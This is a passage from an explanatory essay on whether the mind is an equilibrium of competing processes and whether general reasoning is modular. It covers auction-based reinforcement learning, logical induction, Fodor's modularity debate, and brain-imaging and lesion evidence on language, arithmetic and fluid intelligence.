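*The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) presents a rival model without inhibition, the linear ballistic accumulator. In it, the totals for the possible answers rise independently in straight lines until one reaches a threshold. If a model like this explains the speed and accuracy of people's choices, those measurements alone cannot show that the underlying processes inhibit each other. Recordings from nerve cells provide more direct evidence.

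### Markets inside a mind

The units in these models have no goals. Other models treat the parts of a mind as agents with payoffs. The relevant equilibrium in those models is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The computer scientist Eric Baum built a system of this kind in the 1990s and called it the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It belongs to a line of work that began with John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple programs bid for the right to act and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so that credit passes backwards. If the program that takes the last step towards a goal earns 10, it can afford to bid up to 10 for its turn. The program that acted just before it receives that bid, and can use it to pay the program before that. Baum's machine also introduced new programs and removed those that had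 run out of money.

Baum observed that an agent should bid exactly what its action is worth to the whole system. An action's worth is the total future reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best available agent acts at every later step, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. If every agent bids this amount and the highest bidder acts, the system behaves as well as it can. But Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no proof that the bidding rules in these early systems would produce such bids. Under Holland's rule, winners pay what they bid, so each agent has a reason to bid less than its action is worth.

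Chang and colleagues used a second-price auction instead, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a robot in a maze has two agents, North and East. Moving north is worth 8 to the whole system and east is worth 5, and each agent values winning at what its move is worth. If both bid honestly, North wins, pays 5 and gains 3. North would still pay 5 if it bid 6 or 20, and it would gain nothing if it bid less than 5. East could win only by bidding more than 8, but it would then pay 8 for a move worth 5 and lose 3. Neither agent can do better than bid honestly, whatever the other bids, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. This is a stronger property than being part of a Nash equilibrium.

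This guarantee requires each agent to value winning at what its action is really worth to the whole system. In practice agents don't know this, so Chang and colleagues let the next auction set the value. The winner's gain is

(immediate reward) + γ × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this one)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. An agent's best bid now depends on what later agents will bid, and the guarantee becomes weaker. Honest bidding is still a Nash equilibrium, but others may exist. If the task has a limited number of steps, it is the only Nash equilibrium left after repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

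A bad equilibrium is easy to construct. Suppose one agent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first agent bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0, and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing only its own bid, so the system keeps choosing the worse action.

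The payments have another flaw. If the two highest bids in an auction are 100 and 5, the previous winner receives 100 but the new winner pays only 5. No agent pays the other 95, and the previous winner learns to overvalue the state it produced. Chang and colleagues compare this to a market bubble. They fix it by including at least two copies of every agent. Copies have the same valuation, so at the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are equal, and the new winner pays what the previous one receives.

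The copies also discourage agents from bidding too high, though they don't rule out every bad equilibrium. The earlier example is still an equilibrium if one copy bids 100 and every other agent bids 0, because no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. In an experiment with images, however, the two copies shared the parameters of their bidding rule. If both learned to bid about 100 for something worth 1, the winner would pay about 100, and learning would push their bids down.

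So selfish bidding yields the best overall policy if the agents know the true values of their actions, or if they learn to play the honest equilibrium. Chang and colleagues do not prove that the agents will learn it, and they call the learning dynamics an open problem. Their experiments on small tasks are encouraging. In one, the system had to move along a chain of states and earned a reward only at the far end. Systems without copies failed to find the best policy, and a version that had copies and balanced the payments learned fastest. In another, the system combined rotations and shifts to turn distorted images of digits upright for a classifier, and it earned an average of 0.933 out of a possible 1.

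In all these experiments, the agents' actions were separate from the start. For example, one agent opened a door and another walked to a green square. Chang and colleagues present this "modular structure" as an advantage, because their system adapted faster than a single learner when the reward moved from a green square to a blue one. A mind that worked like this would be highly modular, and an equilibrium among its modules would determine what it did.

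### Beliefs as prices

Markets can also set beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory handles this badly because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

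"Logical Induction" treats each claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. No trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time should be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

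Suppose that every day the reasoner sets a price of 30 cents for shares in claims that some distant digit of π is a 7. About one in ten of these claims will turn out to be true. A trader who sells the shares receives 30 cents each and pays out 10 cents on average, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. To stop these losses, the reasoner must lower its price towards 10 cents, which matches the sensible probability for someone who has no quick way to calculate the digits.

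*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, that a computable sequence of prices with this property always exists. The algorithm that constructs it pools a growing collection of traders into one firm. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm's trades can make almost no profit, however the claims turn out. Traders with different strategies pull the prices in different directions, and the reasoner's beliefs are the prices that balance them.

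Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm shows that coherent beliefs can come from a contest among strategies, none of which has to be a good reasoner. It isn't evidence that any mind works this way. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It also doesn't choose what to think about.

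### Goertzel's population of patterns

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a much broader claim in *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997). In his "psynet" model, a mind is a population of processes that recognise and form patterns, including patterns in each other. These processes, which he calls magicians, can combine to create new ones, and some can destroy others.

Individual processes soon disappear, but a group can last if its members keep recreating each other. For example, a and b might produce c, while b and c produce a, and a and c produce b. Goertzel calls such a group autopoietic, or self-producing, and proposes that thoughts, feelings and beliefs are groups of this kind. These groups are attractors because they re-form after a disturbance. A belief can survive because it is useful for the person's current goals, or merely because its parts sustain each other, which he suggests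 is the main reason many irrational belief systems survive.

For a whole mind to work, the groups must organise themselves into what he calls a dual network. This network is both a hierarchy, which handles perception and action, and a web of associations, which serves as memory. One force creates new forms and moves processes around, while another keeps existing forms in place. If either becomes too strong, the mind becomes unstable or rigid.

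Goertzel's psynet model comes closer than the other models to describing an entire mind as an equilibrium, but it is also the hardest to test. His central claim is that a psynet is both necessary and sufficient for a mind. He acknowledges that this depends on the crucial assumption that the dual network can sustain itself, which he supports with plausibility arguments rather than measurements. He also argues that mental processes evolve by natural selection, but this follows from how he defines fitness, as how well a process matches its neighbours, and from his assumption that processes that match well are more likely to stay where they are. He writes that another of his conclusions, that minds can evolve at high and low levels almost simultaneously, "cries out for mathematical and computational investigation".

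Goertzel's experiments with evolving pictures and melodies show that simulated evolution can produce interesting forms. They do not test whether thoughts are self-producing groups, or whether a system without a dual network could be intelligent. In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel (2006) later described his view as a philosophy that can inspire scientific theories, not a scientific theory itself.

### Is the claim trivial?

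Calling the mind an equilibrium tells us almost nothing if anything that stops changing counts as one, because a stone at the bottom of a hill and a calculator that has finished a sum also qualify. Calling it a Nash equilibrium is just as uninformative if we can choose any payoffs we like. Any behavior by a group of agents is a Nash equilibrium under some set of payoffs, such as one that rewards each agent for doing exactly what it did.

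This is a good objection to the bare claim that a mind is an equilibrium. To be informative, the claim has to name the competing processes, say which quantity settles and over what period, and predict what will happen when someone interferes. The simple models make such predictions:

- **Removing a competitor.** In the two-unit choice model with inhibition of 0.5, disabling B raises A from 0.8 to 1.0. In a system that sends each question to exactly one part, disabling an unused part changes nothing. In Brown and Heathcote's race, removing a rival may change which answer wins, but the other total rises no faster than before.
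- **Disturbing the activity.** After a small push, activity should return to where it was. After a large enough push, a system with two attractors should settle in the other one, even though its input is the same.
- **Changing the payoffs.** If researchers specify the agents' payoffs in advance and then change them, the agents should move to the new equilibrium and not merely to one that somebody worked out afterwards.

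A system can fail these tests. For example, the asymmetric pair of Hopfield units keeps switching on and off in turn, so its activity never settles.

Passing only some of the tests would also be informative. A system may return to its old state after a disturbance without containing any competition. Abilities that strengthen one another can also reach a stable state, and such mutual strengthening is one proposed explanation of why scores on different mental tests are correlated. Removing one of these abilities would weaken the others, whereas removing a competitor strengthens its rival. So the equilibrium view consists mostly of its claim that processes compete, and the claim that they reach a stable state adds rather little.

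### Does thought ever settle?

People's thoughts keep changing even when they sit in a quiet room. A mind literally at rest would have stopped thinking, so "equilibrium" seems a strange word for a working mind.

One reply is that a system can settle quickly while the conditions around it change slowly. Suppose the inputs in the two-unit model swap, so that A receives 0.8 and B receives 1.0. With inhibition of 0.5, the equilibrium moves from A = 0.8 and B = 0.4 to A = 0.4 and B = 0.8, and the activity follows it. The network always stays close to an equilibrium that keeps moving. Learning can also move the equilibrium, and the strategies a network learns may compete for much longer than any single decision lasts.

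Strong inhibition makes the network slower to change its answer. If A has won with inhibition of 2, it stays active even after the inputs are exchanged. A's activity falls to 0.8, which still inhibits B by 1.6, more than B's input of 1.0. B can take over only if its input exceeds 1.6.

A system in a metastable state stays there for a while before noise or a slow internal change moves it on. Suppose A has won with the original inputs but then tires, and its effective input gradually falls from 1.0. B stays silent until A's input drops below 0.4, and then B suddenly takes over. If A recovers while B tires, A returns once B's input drops below 0.5. The network alternates between two states that each look stable for a time, much as people see an ambiguous drawing of a cube first one way and then the other. "Equilibrium" describes each pause reasonably well but not the whole sequence. Asymmetric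 weights can also produce sequences, and Hopfield cites experiments in which they made a circuit of six electronic "neurons" step through a series of states.

A more damaging possibility is that the system acts before it settles, so that its behaviour depends on how its activity changes along the way rather than on its final state. This happens in the choice model when inhibition equals the leak. If both are 1 and the inputs to A and B are 1.0 and 0.8, the sum of the two activities settles near 0.9, but the difference between them keeps growing by 0.2 per unit of time. If the threshold for a response is 0.8, A reaches it after about 3.5 units of time, while B is at 0.1 and still falling, so the network responds before it reaches equilibrium.

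This version of the model also decides best. Bogacz and colleagues explain that when leak and inhibition are equal and strong, it approximates the statistical test that decides fastest on average for a given error rate. An ideal decision-maker of this kind would have competing processes that were not in equilibrium when it chose. Evidence of competition therefore doesn't show whether a system settles, and researchers have to follow its activity over time to find out.

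## Can general reasoning be modular?

Fodor's case against modular reasoning, in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), starts from reflexes. He calls them "dumb" because they involve no inference and are unaffected by what the person believes and wants. People blink when a friend jabs a finger towards their eye, even if they are certain the friend would never touch it. Perception does involve inference, which is needed to get a solid scene from a flat image, but like a reflex it is unaffected by beliefs and wants. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Choosing a chess move also takes inference, but it depends on the player's beliefs and wants as well as the position, including whether the player wants to win and what the player thinks the opponent believes.

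Fodor called the systems that settle what a person believes "central". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument about them in steps, which shorten to these:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling a belief is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An informationally encapsulated system cannot carry out a process with these properties.
4. Modular systems are informationally encapsulated.
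5. So central systems are not modular.

A process is isotropic if anything the person knows could turn out to be relevant to it. In Fodor's example, botany could constrain astronomy if someone found a way to connect them. A process is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a hypothesis depends on features of the whole belief system, such as how simple the system is with that hypothesis in it.

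### One cause or three

Suppose someone wakes to find the oven clock flashing, the freezer thawing and a flatmate who has overslept. Each night, each has a 1 in 50 chance of happening for a separate reason. There is also a 1 in 100 chance of a power cut, which would cause all three, because the flatmate's alarm runs on mains electricity.

A module with information only about clocks would conclude that the clock was faulty, since that is twice as likely as a power cut. By the same reasoning, a module for food storage would conclude that the freezer was at fault, and a module for people would conclude that the flatmate was. But the chance of three unrelated faults in one night is 1 in 125,000, which makes a power cut 1,250 times as likely. Each module would have reasoned correctly from its own information, and all three would probably be wrong. The power cut is the better explanation because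 it is simpler overall, which can't be worked out from any one module's information.

No one could list the relevant facts in advance, either. For example, a half-forgotten notice about roadworks that someone read last week would be further evidence of a power cut.

This supports Fodor's third premise, but the parts might need to share only a little information. Each module could output how likely its observation was under each explanation, and a fourth process could multiply these numbers without any information about clocks, food or people. The fourth process would not be encapsulated, since it uses information from all the others, but the whole system could still be nearly decomposable. Fodor's argument therefore rules out a mind made only of encapsulated parts, but not one that includes other kinds of separate parts. The fourth process could not explain why anyone considered a power cut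 in the first place.

The second premise is easier to dispute because it relies on an analogy with science. Scientists have years to connect botany with astronomy, whereas most people have a few seconds to explain a flashing clock. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), the psychologist John Morton objected that he could not believe in the integrity of his own belief system as Fodor believed in his. People do hold beliefs that they never bring together, but this shows only that they often fail to use what they know, not that a barrier prevents them from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the argument requires only that reasoning be relatively global, which is hard to deny.

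In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" in studying thought, and he suspected that this was because thought isn't modular. He believed that global processes are poor subjects for computational models and probably lack specialised brain structures. But the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active during many different difficult tasks, is a candidate for such a structure.

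Fodor's pessimism about computation also seems too strong. The energy of a Hopfield network is a property of the whole network, yet each unit lowers it by responding only to its own input. Beliefs that supported or inhibited one another could settle on the power cut as an explanation in the same way, which would make reasoning an equilibrium of competing explanations. But such a network may get stuck in a state that is not the best one. It can also weigh the roadworks notice only if a connection to it already exists, so it does not solve Fodor's harder problem of how the relevant beliefs are brought together in the first place.

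### Three arguments for a mind made of modules

According to Barrett and Kurzban, evolutionary psychologists instead proposed that reasoning, judgement and decision making might be modular too. Cosmides and Tooby, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers all defend versions of this view, known as massive modularity. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, Carruthers defines a module by taking the main arguments for the view and asking what sort of module they support.

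The argument from evolved design runs as follows:

1. Evolution builds biological systems step by step.
2. A complex system built in this way needs parts that work on their own and can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind is probably modular throughout.

This argument is close to Simon's parable of the watchmakers. The problem is the second premise, because some traits cannot change separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of having two lungs, which depends on the same developmental mechanisms as the body's left-right symmetry. Constraints on how brains grow also seem to prevent one brain area from changing size independently of the rest. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular mind is not necessarily the best design, and that evolution might not have produced it even if it were.

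In Cosmides and Tooby's stronger version of the argument, natural selection favoured specialised modules because they would have solved our ancestors' recurring problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates, faster and more reliably than anything general. The philosopher Richard Samuels replies that a few general problem-solvers could do as well if they had a library of specialised programs, just as a cook with a good recipe can bake bread as quickly as a machine that makes nothing else. The fact that people have specialised know-how is therefore poor evidence that they have specialised modules.

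The argument from animal minds is shorter:

1. Animal minds are modular throughout.
2. Human minds are animal minds with a series of small additions.
3. So the human mind is probably modular throughout.

Carruthers never states the argument in this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the reconstruction and two objections to it from Wilson's *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (2008). The first objection is that the evidence from animals mostly shows learning mechanisms that each deal with a particular domain, and a mechanism can be specific to a domain without being a module in Carruthers's sense. The second is that small additions can accumulate, just as one hole in the wall between two of Simon's rooms would hardly affect their temperatures but a thousand holes would leave no wall.

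The third argument is about computational tractability, which means that a computation is feasible with the time and energy available:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. All its computations must be tractable.
3. A computation is tractable only in a system that cannot access at least some of the information held elsewhere.
4. So the mind consists entirely of systems with limited access.
5. So the mind is probably modular throughout.

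The worry behind the third premise is real, since checking 300 beliefs for consistency by listing every combination of true and false would take about 2 × 10^90 lines, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Samuels points out that a system can have access to all its information without consulting all of it. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. It checks at most 20 entries, although it has access to all of them. *Nativist Models of the Mind* also denies that a general processor with access to all of a person's beliefs and theories must be intractable, though it finds no decisive argument against massive modularity either.

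Encapsulation would not guarantee tractability anyway. A module with only 300 beliefs of its own could still attempt the impossible table.

Samuels's objection succeeds against the third premise, but a sorted list is an easy case because it is already ordered by the property being searched for. A notice about roadworks may be relevant to a thawing freezer, but nobody would file it under that heading. Tractable reasoning without encapsulation still needs a quick way to find what is relevant, and the objection does not provide one.

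### Does weaker encapsulation rescue the view?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects on empirical grounds. He argues that even perception and language rarely have the features Fodor lists for modules, citing the effects of sight on hearing and of context on speech. He finds the evidence for modules in reasoning no better. Some psychologists have proposed a module for social exchange, which would detect when someone has taken a benefit without giving what they owed in return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who lose this ability also have other social impairments. This lack of a dissociation does not rule out a separate module, since one injury can easily damage two neighbouring systems.

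Carruthers accepts that central modules can't be encapsulated in Fodor's sense, which he calls narrow-scope. He adds a weaker, wide-scope kind of encapsulation, in which a system can use some outside information but not all of it. *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* describes a module as closed to *most* of the information elsewhere in the mind but able to take in all sorts of content. For example, a module for choosing actions might take the strongest current desire and query other systems for beliefs about how to satisfy it.

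This avoids Fodor's conclusion by rejecting his fourth premise. Prinz objects that the word "encapsulation" is now misleading, because a system with only wide-scope encapsulation is unencapsulated by Fodor's standard.

A deeper difficulty is what "cannot use" means. If the system that explains the flashing clock can never use certain beliefs, it will miss the power cut whenever the explanation depends on one of them, and Fodor's argument applies to it again. If the system just does not consult most beliefs on any one occasion, the same is true of Samuels's general problem-solver and of anything else that finishes its work in time. Carruthers needs a limit weaker than the first and stronger than the second, and the argument from tractability does not provide one.

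Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2022 critique by Pietraszewski and Wertz, who say that defenders of massive modularity use "modularity" to mean functional specialisation, while opponents use it to mean encapsulation, so both could be right. Egeland (2024) replies that most defenders also claim that modules are domain-specific, and that some opponents deny this. On his account, the two sides still disagree about, for instance, whether people reason about social exchange with machinery they use for little else.

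### How specialised parts could have new thoughts

People often combine ideas from different domains, but a mind made only of specialised modules seems to lack a mechanism for combining them. If a general mechanism did this, the mind would not be entirely modular. The same problem arises earlier, when something has to send each input to the right module. To solve this, the psychologist Clark Barrett proposes a shared pool of information from which each module takes up whatever fits it, as an enzyme binds to the right molecule.

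For combination, Carruthers relies on language, which can put almost any two ideas in one sentence. "The keys are to the left of the blue wall" joins a direction to a colour, even if separate systems supplied them. His proposal works in a cycle:

1. Several modules pass their conclusions to the language system, which builds a sentence from them.
2. The person says the sentence silently.
3. The speech-perception system processes this inner speech much as if someone else had spoken.
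4. Its meaning becomes available to the other modules, which draw their own conclusions from it.
5. Those conclusions go into the next sentence.

Mental rehearsal works similarly for actions. A person imagines moving a sofa through a doorway, the visual system responds to the imagined scene, and the person sees that the sofa would jam. In both cases, a specialised system performs a new task because its output comes back to it as input.

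In the example of the flat, the silent sentence might be "the clock, the freezer and the alarm all failed last night". A module for reasoning about electricity could then receive all three facts together. This process requires no central reasoner and takes several steps, which fits the slowness of deliberate reasoning.

The proposal doesn't explain, though, what picks those three facts for the sentence out of everything else the person had noticed that morning. If the language system picks them because they are relevant to each other, it is already doing the general reasoning that the sentence was meant to explain. If it picks them at random, useful combinations will be rare. The proposal also doesn't explain what interprets the sentence as a whole. If the clock module takes in only the part about the clock and the food module only the part about the freezer, the facts are separated again.

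The proposal does at least predict that people who lose language will also lose much of their ability to combine ideas across domains, unless mental images can combine them instead.

### Yudkowsky's subsystems

AI researchers have also debated this question, along with what a designer would have to build. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argues that intelligence is a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems. He credits Cosmides and Tooby for much of his outlook. He describes five levels of organisation, each built on the ones before: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, in which thoughts follow one another towards a goal.

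His subsystems do internal jobs, unlike a set of tools for separate tasks. The heart, he points out, supplies the rest of the body with oxygen, so losing it would kill a person, not just make them slightly worse at hunting. A subsystem that forms concepts would likewise be specialised for an internal job on which nearly every outward ability depends.

Damage to such a subsystem would impair almost everything, so researchers who looked only for double dissociations between tasks would miss it and might conclude that the system had no specialised parts. The mind Yudkowsky describes has functionally specialised parts, but they depend on one another too much to keep working alone.

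He blamed earlier failures in AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple process behind all of intelligence. He thought neural networks could learn many kinds of problem but were not generally intelligent. Language models have since weakened this complaint. Their designers specify a stack of similar layers and a way to train them, and the trained models that Han and colleagues tested did well on many different kinds of task. So the design of a broadly capable system can be fairly simple, though the trained network may still contain many interdependent subsystems that nobody designed individually.

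### Is general intelligence compact?

The forum essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* frames the question in terms of optimisers, which are procedures that search for good solutions. Intelligence is compact if one efficient procedure can deal with most real problems without being an assembly of narrower ones. Otherwise it is an ensemble, which selects or generates a narrow procedure for each kind of problem. According to the essay, the distinction matters because improvements should spread more easily between domains in a compact system, so AI could advance faster.

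One of its arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each of two boxes may or may not contain a prize, which gives four cases. Opening the left box first finds a prize immediately in two of them, and so does opening the right box first. But if the left box never has the only prize, three cases remain, and opening the right box first succeeds in two of them while opening the left first succeeds in one. A general method can therefore outperform others if the world is regular enough, but the theorems don't specify how regular the real world is.

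The essay relies more on evidence from people. Some brain injuries destroy the ability to recognise faces but not objects, and rare cases show the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay treats this narrowing as strong evidence against a general procedure for perception, and tentatively concludes that human intelligence is an ensemble.

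The inference from narrowing is doubtful. A general learner that saw thousands of human faces and hardly any monkeys would also become better at human faces. The babies' results show what skill they learned, but the method they used to learn it could be either narrow or general.

A commenter on the essay allows for this by distinguishing three designs instead of the essay's two. A system might apply the same process to every task, use a fixed set of special processes, or create special processes as new tasks require them. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about the third design. That design is also the most plausible description of people, who can learn chess or the piano but get little better at one by practising the other. A better way of creating skills would help in every new domain, even if none of the resulting skills did.

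### One algorithm or many

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI and the brain, think the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. Byrnes says each region learns to model whatever information reaches it, and regions specialise because they have different connections. For example, a region that receives signals from the eyes learns about sights.

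In people born blind, the "visual" cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. This is some evidence that the cortex shares a general learning algorithm, but it does not prove that the algorithm is identical everywhere. Yudkowsky mentions that anatomists divide each half of the cortex into 52 areas by the arrangement of their cells, and these differences might affect how the areas learn. Even if the whole cortex shares an algorithm, the rest of the brain may not use it, and much of the brain lies outside the cortex.

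It may seem that a single algorithm would leave no room for modules. After all, a language module and a module for locating sounds ought to do different things with the same noise. But two copies of one learning algorithm will do different things with it if they have had different training. If nothing connects the copies, each will even be encapsulated. The number of learning algorithms and the separateness of the finished parts can vary independently, as four simple systems show:

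| | Separate parts | No separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| **One learning algorithm** | The colour-word network, whose two pathways learned by the same rule | Hopfield's network, which stores every memory in the same weights |
| **Several algorithms** | Sealed devices, each with its own way of learning about food, faces or speech | Different learning procedures that all rewrite one shared store of beliefs |

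Cannell and Byrnes could therefore be right about learning while Carruthers was right about the adult mind. The braille readers show that a brain region can take up a new job, but not whether it can then draw on everything else the reader knows. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the adult brain. Similarly, a patient who can recognise objects but not faces is evidence of how the adult brain divides its work, but offers very little evidence about whether we evolved a separate way of learning faces.

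## Specialisation and competition in the brain

In the frontal lobe, areas that respond to language lie next to areas that respond to difficult tasks of almost any kind, and their exact positions vary from person to person. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues give this as a reason why studies of frontal damage are hard to interpret. Brain scans have the same problem. If researchers average scans from different people, the two kinds of area blur together, and the strip between them seems to respond to both language and difficult tasks.

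### Finding a network in one person at a time

The usual remedy is a localiser, a short task that finds an area in one person's brain so that researchers can then test what else it responds to. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used one in 1997 for an area that responds to faces. Rebecca Saxe and Evelina Fedorenko later adapted the method to reasoning about other minds and to language. A localiser study of language goes roughly like this:

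1. The participant lies in the scanner and reads sentences and lists of made-up words.
2. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, the researchers test whether activity is higher for sentences. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so the difference should mostly reflect grammar and meaning.
3. They mark the voxels that pass the test in that person.
4. They measure how the marked voxels respond to other tasks, using scans that played no part in step 3.

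Step 4 needs fresh scans because some voxels pass the test by luck. Similarly, if a thousand people toss coins and you pick the ten who got the most heads, they will look skilled, but their advantage will disappear when they toss again.

The same recipe works for other networks with a different pair of conditions:

| Network | Condition that should engage it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Reading sentences | Reading lists of made-up words |
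| Theory of mind | Stories about someone's false belief | Stories about an out-of-date photograph |
| Multiple-demand | Remembering eight locations in a grid | Remembering four |

The photograph stories are a clever control because they require the reader to keep track of an outdated record, as stories about false beliefs do, but the record isn't in anyone's mind. If someone photographs an apple on a tree and the apple then falls, the photograph is outdated in much the same way as the belief of a person who left before the apple fell.

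In *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*, the language network became active for meaningful sentences, while neighbouring networks hardly responded or became less active. The pattern held in two separately recruited groups. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, have since mapped the network in more than 800 people. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, report that the response does not depend on one reading exercise. Using more natural material, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, found that activity in the language network followed the words, while activity in the theory-of-mind network followed what people were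 thinking.

The multiple-demand network, named by the neuroscientist John Duncan, responds to many kinds of difficult task rather than specialising in a subject such as language or faces. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* describes nine patches across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, and reports that the exact pattern of activity within them changes with the demand. The multiple-demand network may not be a single network. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* divided the frontal cortex more finely and compared hard and easy versions of eight tasks. One network responded to difficulty in all eight tasks, a second in five and a third in four.

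The language network responded in three of the eight tasks, but the hard versions of those three also involved more reading or listening, so the responses don't necessarily count against its specialisation. The name "multiple-demand" also has limits. Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, report that some demands common to many tasks make these regions less active.

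Few specialists now dispute how the brain is broadly organised. Han, Fedorenko and colleagues write that virtually every neurotypical brain has the same separate networks for language, formal reasoning, and thinking about other minds and the physical world. But this evidence all comes from scans of healthy brains, which can't show whether a task depends on a particular region.

### Arithmetic without grammar

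Some researchers have suggested that people do arithmetic with the same mechanisms they use for grammar, because the two have similar structures. Order matters in both. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" use the same words but mean different things, just as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 use the same numbers but give different results. Both also allow nesting, since an expression in brackets can sit inside a larger one much as a relative clause sits inside a sentence.

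*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) tested this on three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain, around the areas that support language. All three had severe trouble with grammar. They matched reversible sentences to pictures no better than chance, and none could form a new clause.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding written reversible sentences (guessing gives 50) | 42/100 | 43/100 | 49/100 |
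| Judging whether a written sentence is grammatical (guessing gives 20) | 26/40 | 35/40 | 21/40 |
| Subtractions in both orders | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
| Divisions in both orders | 37/40 | 34/40 | 38/40 |
| Sums that depend on brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

The men's scores on sums with brackets look less impressive than the rest, but only seven of their 52 wrong answers to these sums matched what they would have got by ignoring the brackets. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), for example, that would mean working from left to right and getting 24 instead of 6. The men could also produce endless new numbers by rule. When S.O. had to keep writing a bigger number that was still below a limit, he went from 2.9 to 2.99 and 2.995, then raised the last digit, then went back to adding nines.

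They were probably not doing the sums silently in words either. S.O. could write the correct number word for only 14% of the quantities he saw, but the correct digits for all of them.

The table also shows that S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical training, could still judge whether most written sentences were grammatical, so he had kept some of his grammar. P.R. is the clearer case, with a score of 21 out of 40 on those judgements.

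So adults can still do arithmetic after losing the ability to use grammar in language. Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may have separate mechanisms for the structure of sentences and the structure of sums, or it may have one mechanism for both, which the damage cut off from language but not from numbers. The men's scores would be the same either way, so they don't establish that arithmetic has its own module.

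Evidence from larger groups of patients is less clear. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* found that patients with damage to areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes that also support language tended to have trouble with exact numbers. The association disappeared once the analysis controlled for the severity of each patient's language disorder. Exact arithmetic might use language after all, or a stroke large enough to damage one ability might often damage the other. Three men who calculated well without grammar are stronger evidence than a correlation on whether adults need grammar to calculate. But many people with intact language may still use it for arithmetic, for instance to recall "seven eights are fifty-six".

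*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) surveys this evidence and describes accumulating support for a separation between language and arithmetic. Nested sums and formulae mainly engage parietal and other regions outside the language network, and professional mathematicians show the same pattern when they judge mathematical statements. However, the two domains interact in a handful of experiments. In one, the structure of a sum primed people for a similar structure in language. Kisako and colleagues still call arithmetic a particularly debatable case, and that seems about right. Varley's second explanation would lead us to expect a priming effect, but two separate mechanisms that exchange information could also produce one.

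### Which damage lowers fluid intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, such as finding the next shape in an unfamiliar series. It is the closest thing to general intelligence that a clinic can measure in an hour, so brain damage that lowers it is especially relevant here.

In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) examined 80 patients with damage confined to limited areas of the cortex. Damage to the regions that are active during intelligence tests predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues later tested, in the same 80 patients, whether damage to the neighbouring language areas might explain the loss instead.

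Nobody had tested these patients before their injuries, so the researchers had to estimate what they had lost. They used data from 33 healthy people to work out how to predict scores on two sets of puzzles from age and a test of pronouncing written words. They then compared each patient's actual puzzle scores with the predicted ones. The pronunciation test is a reasonable guide to a person's earlier ability because the ability to pronounce written words usually survives brain damage better than puzzle-solving does.

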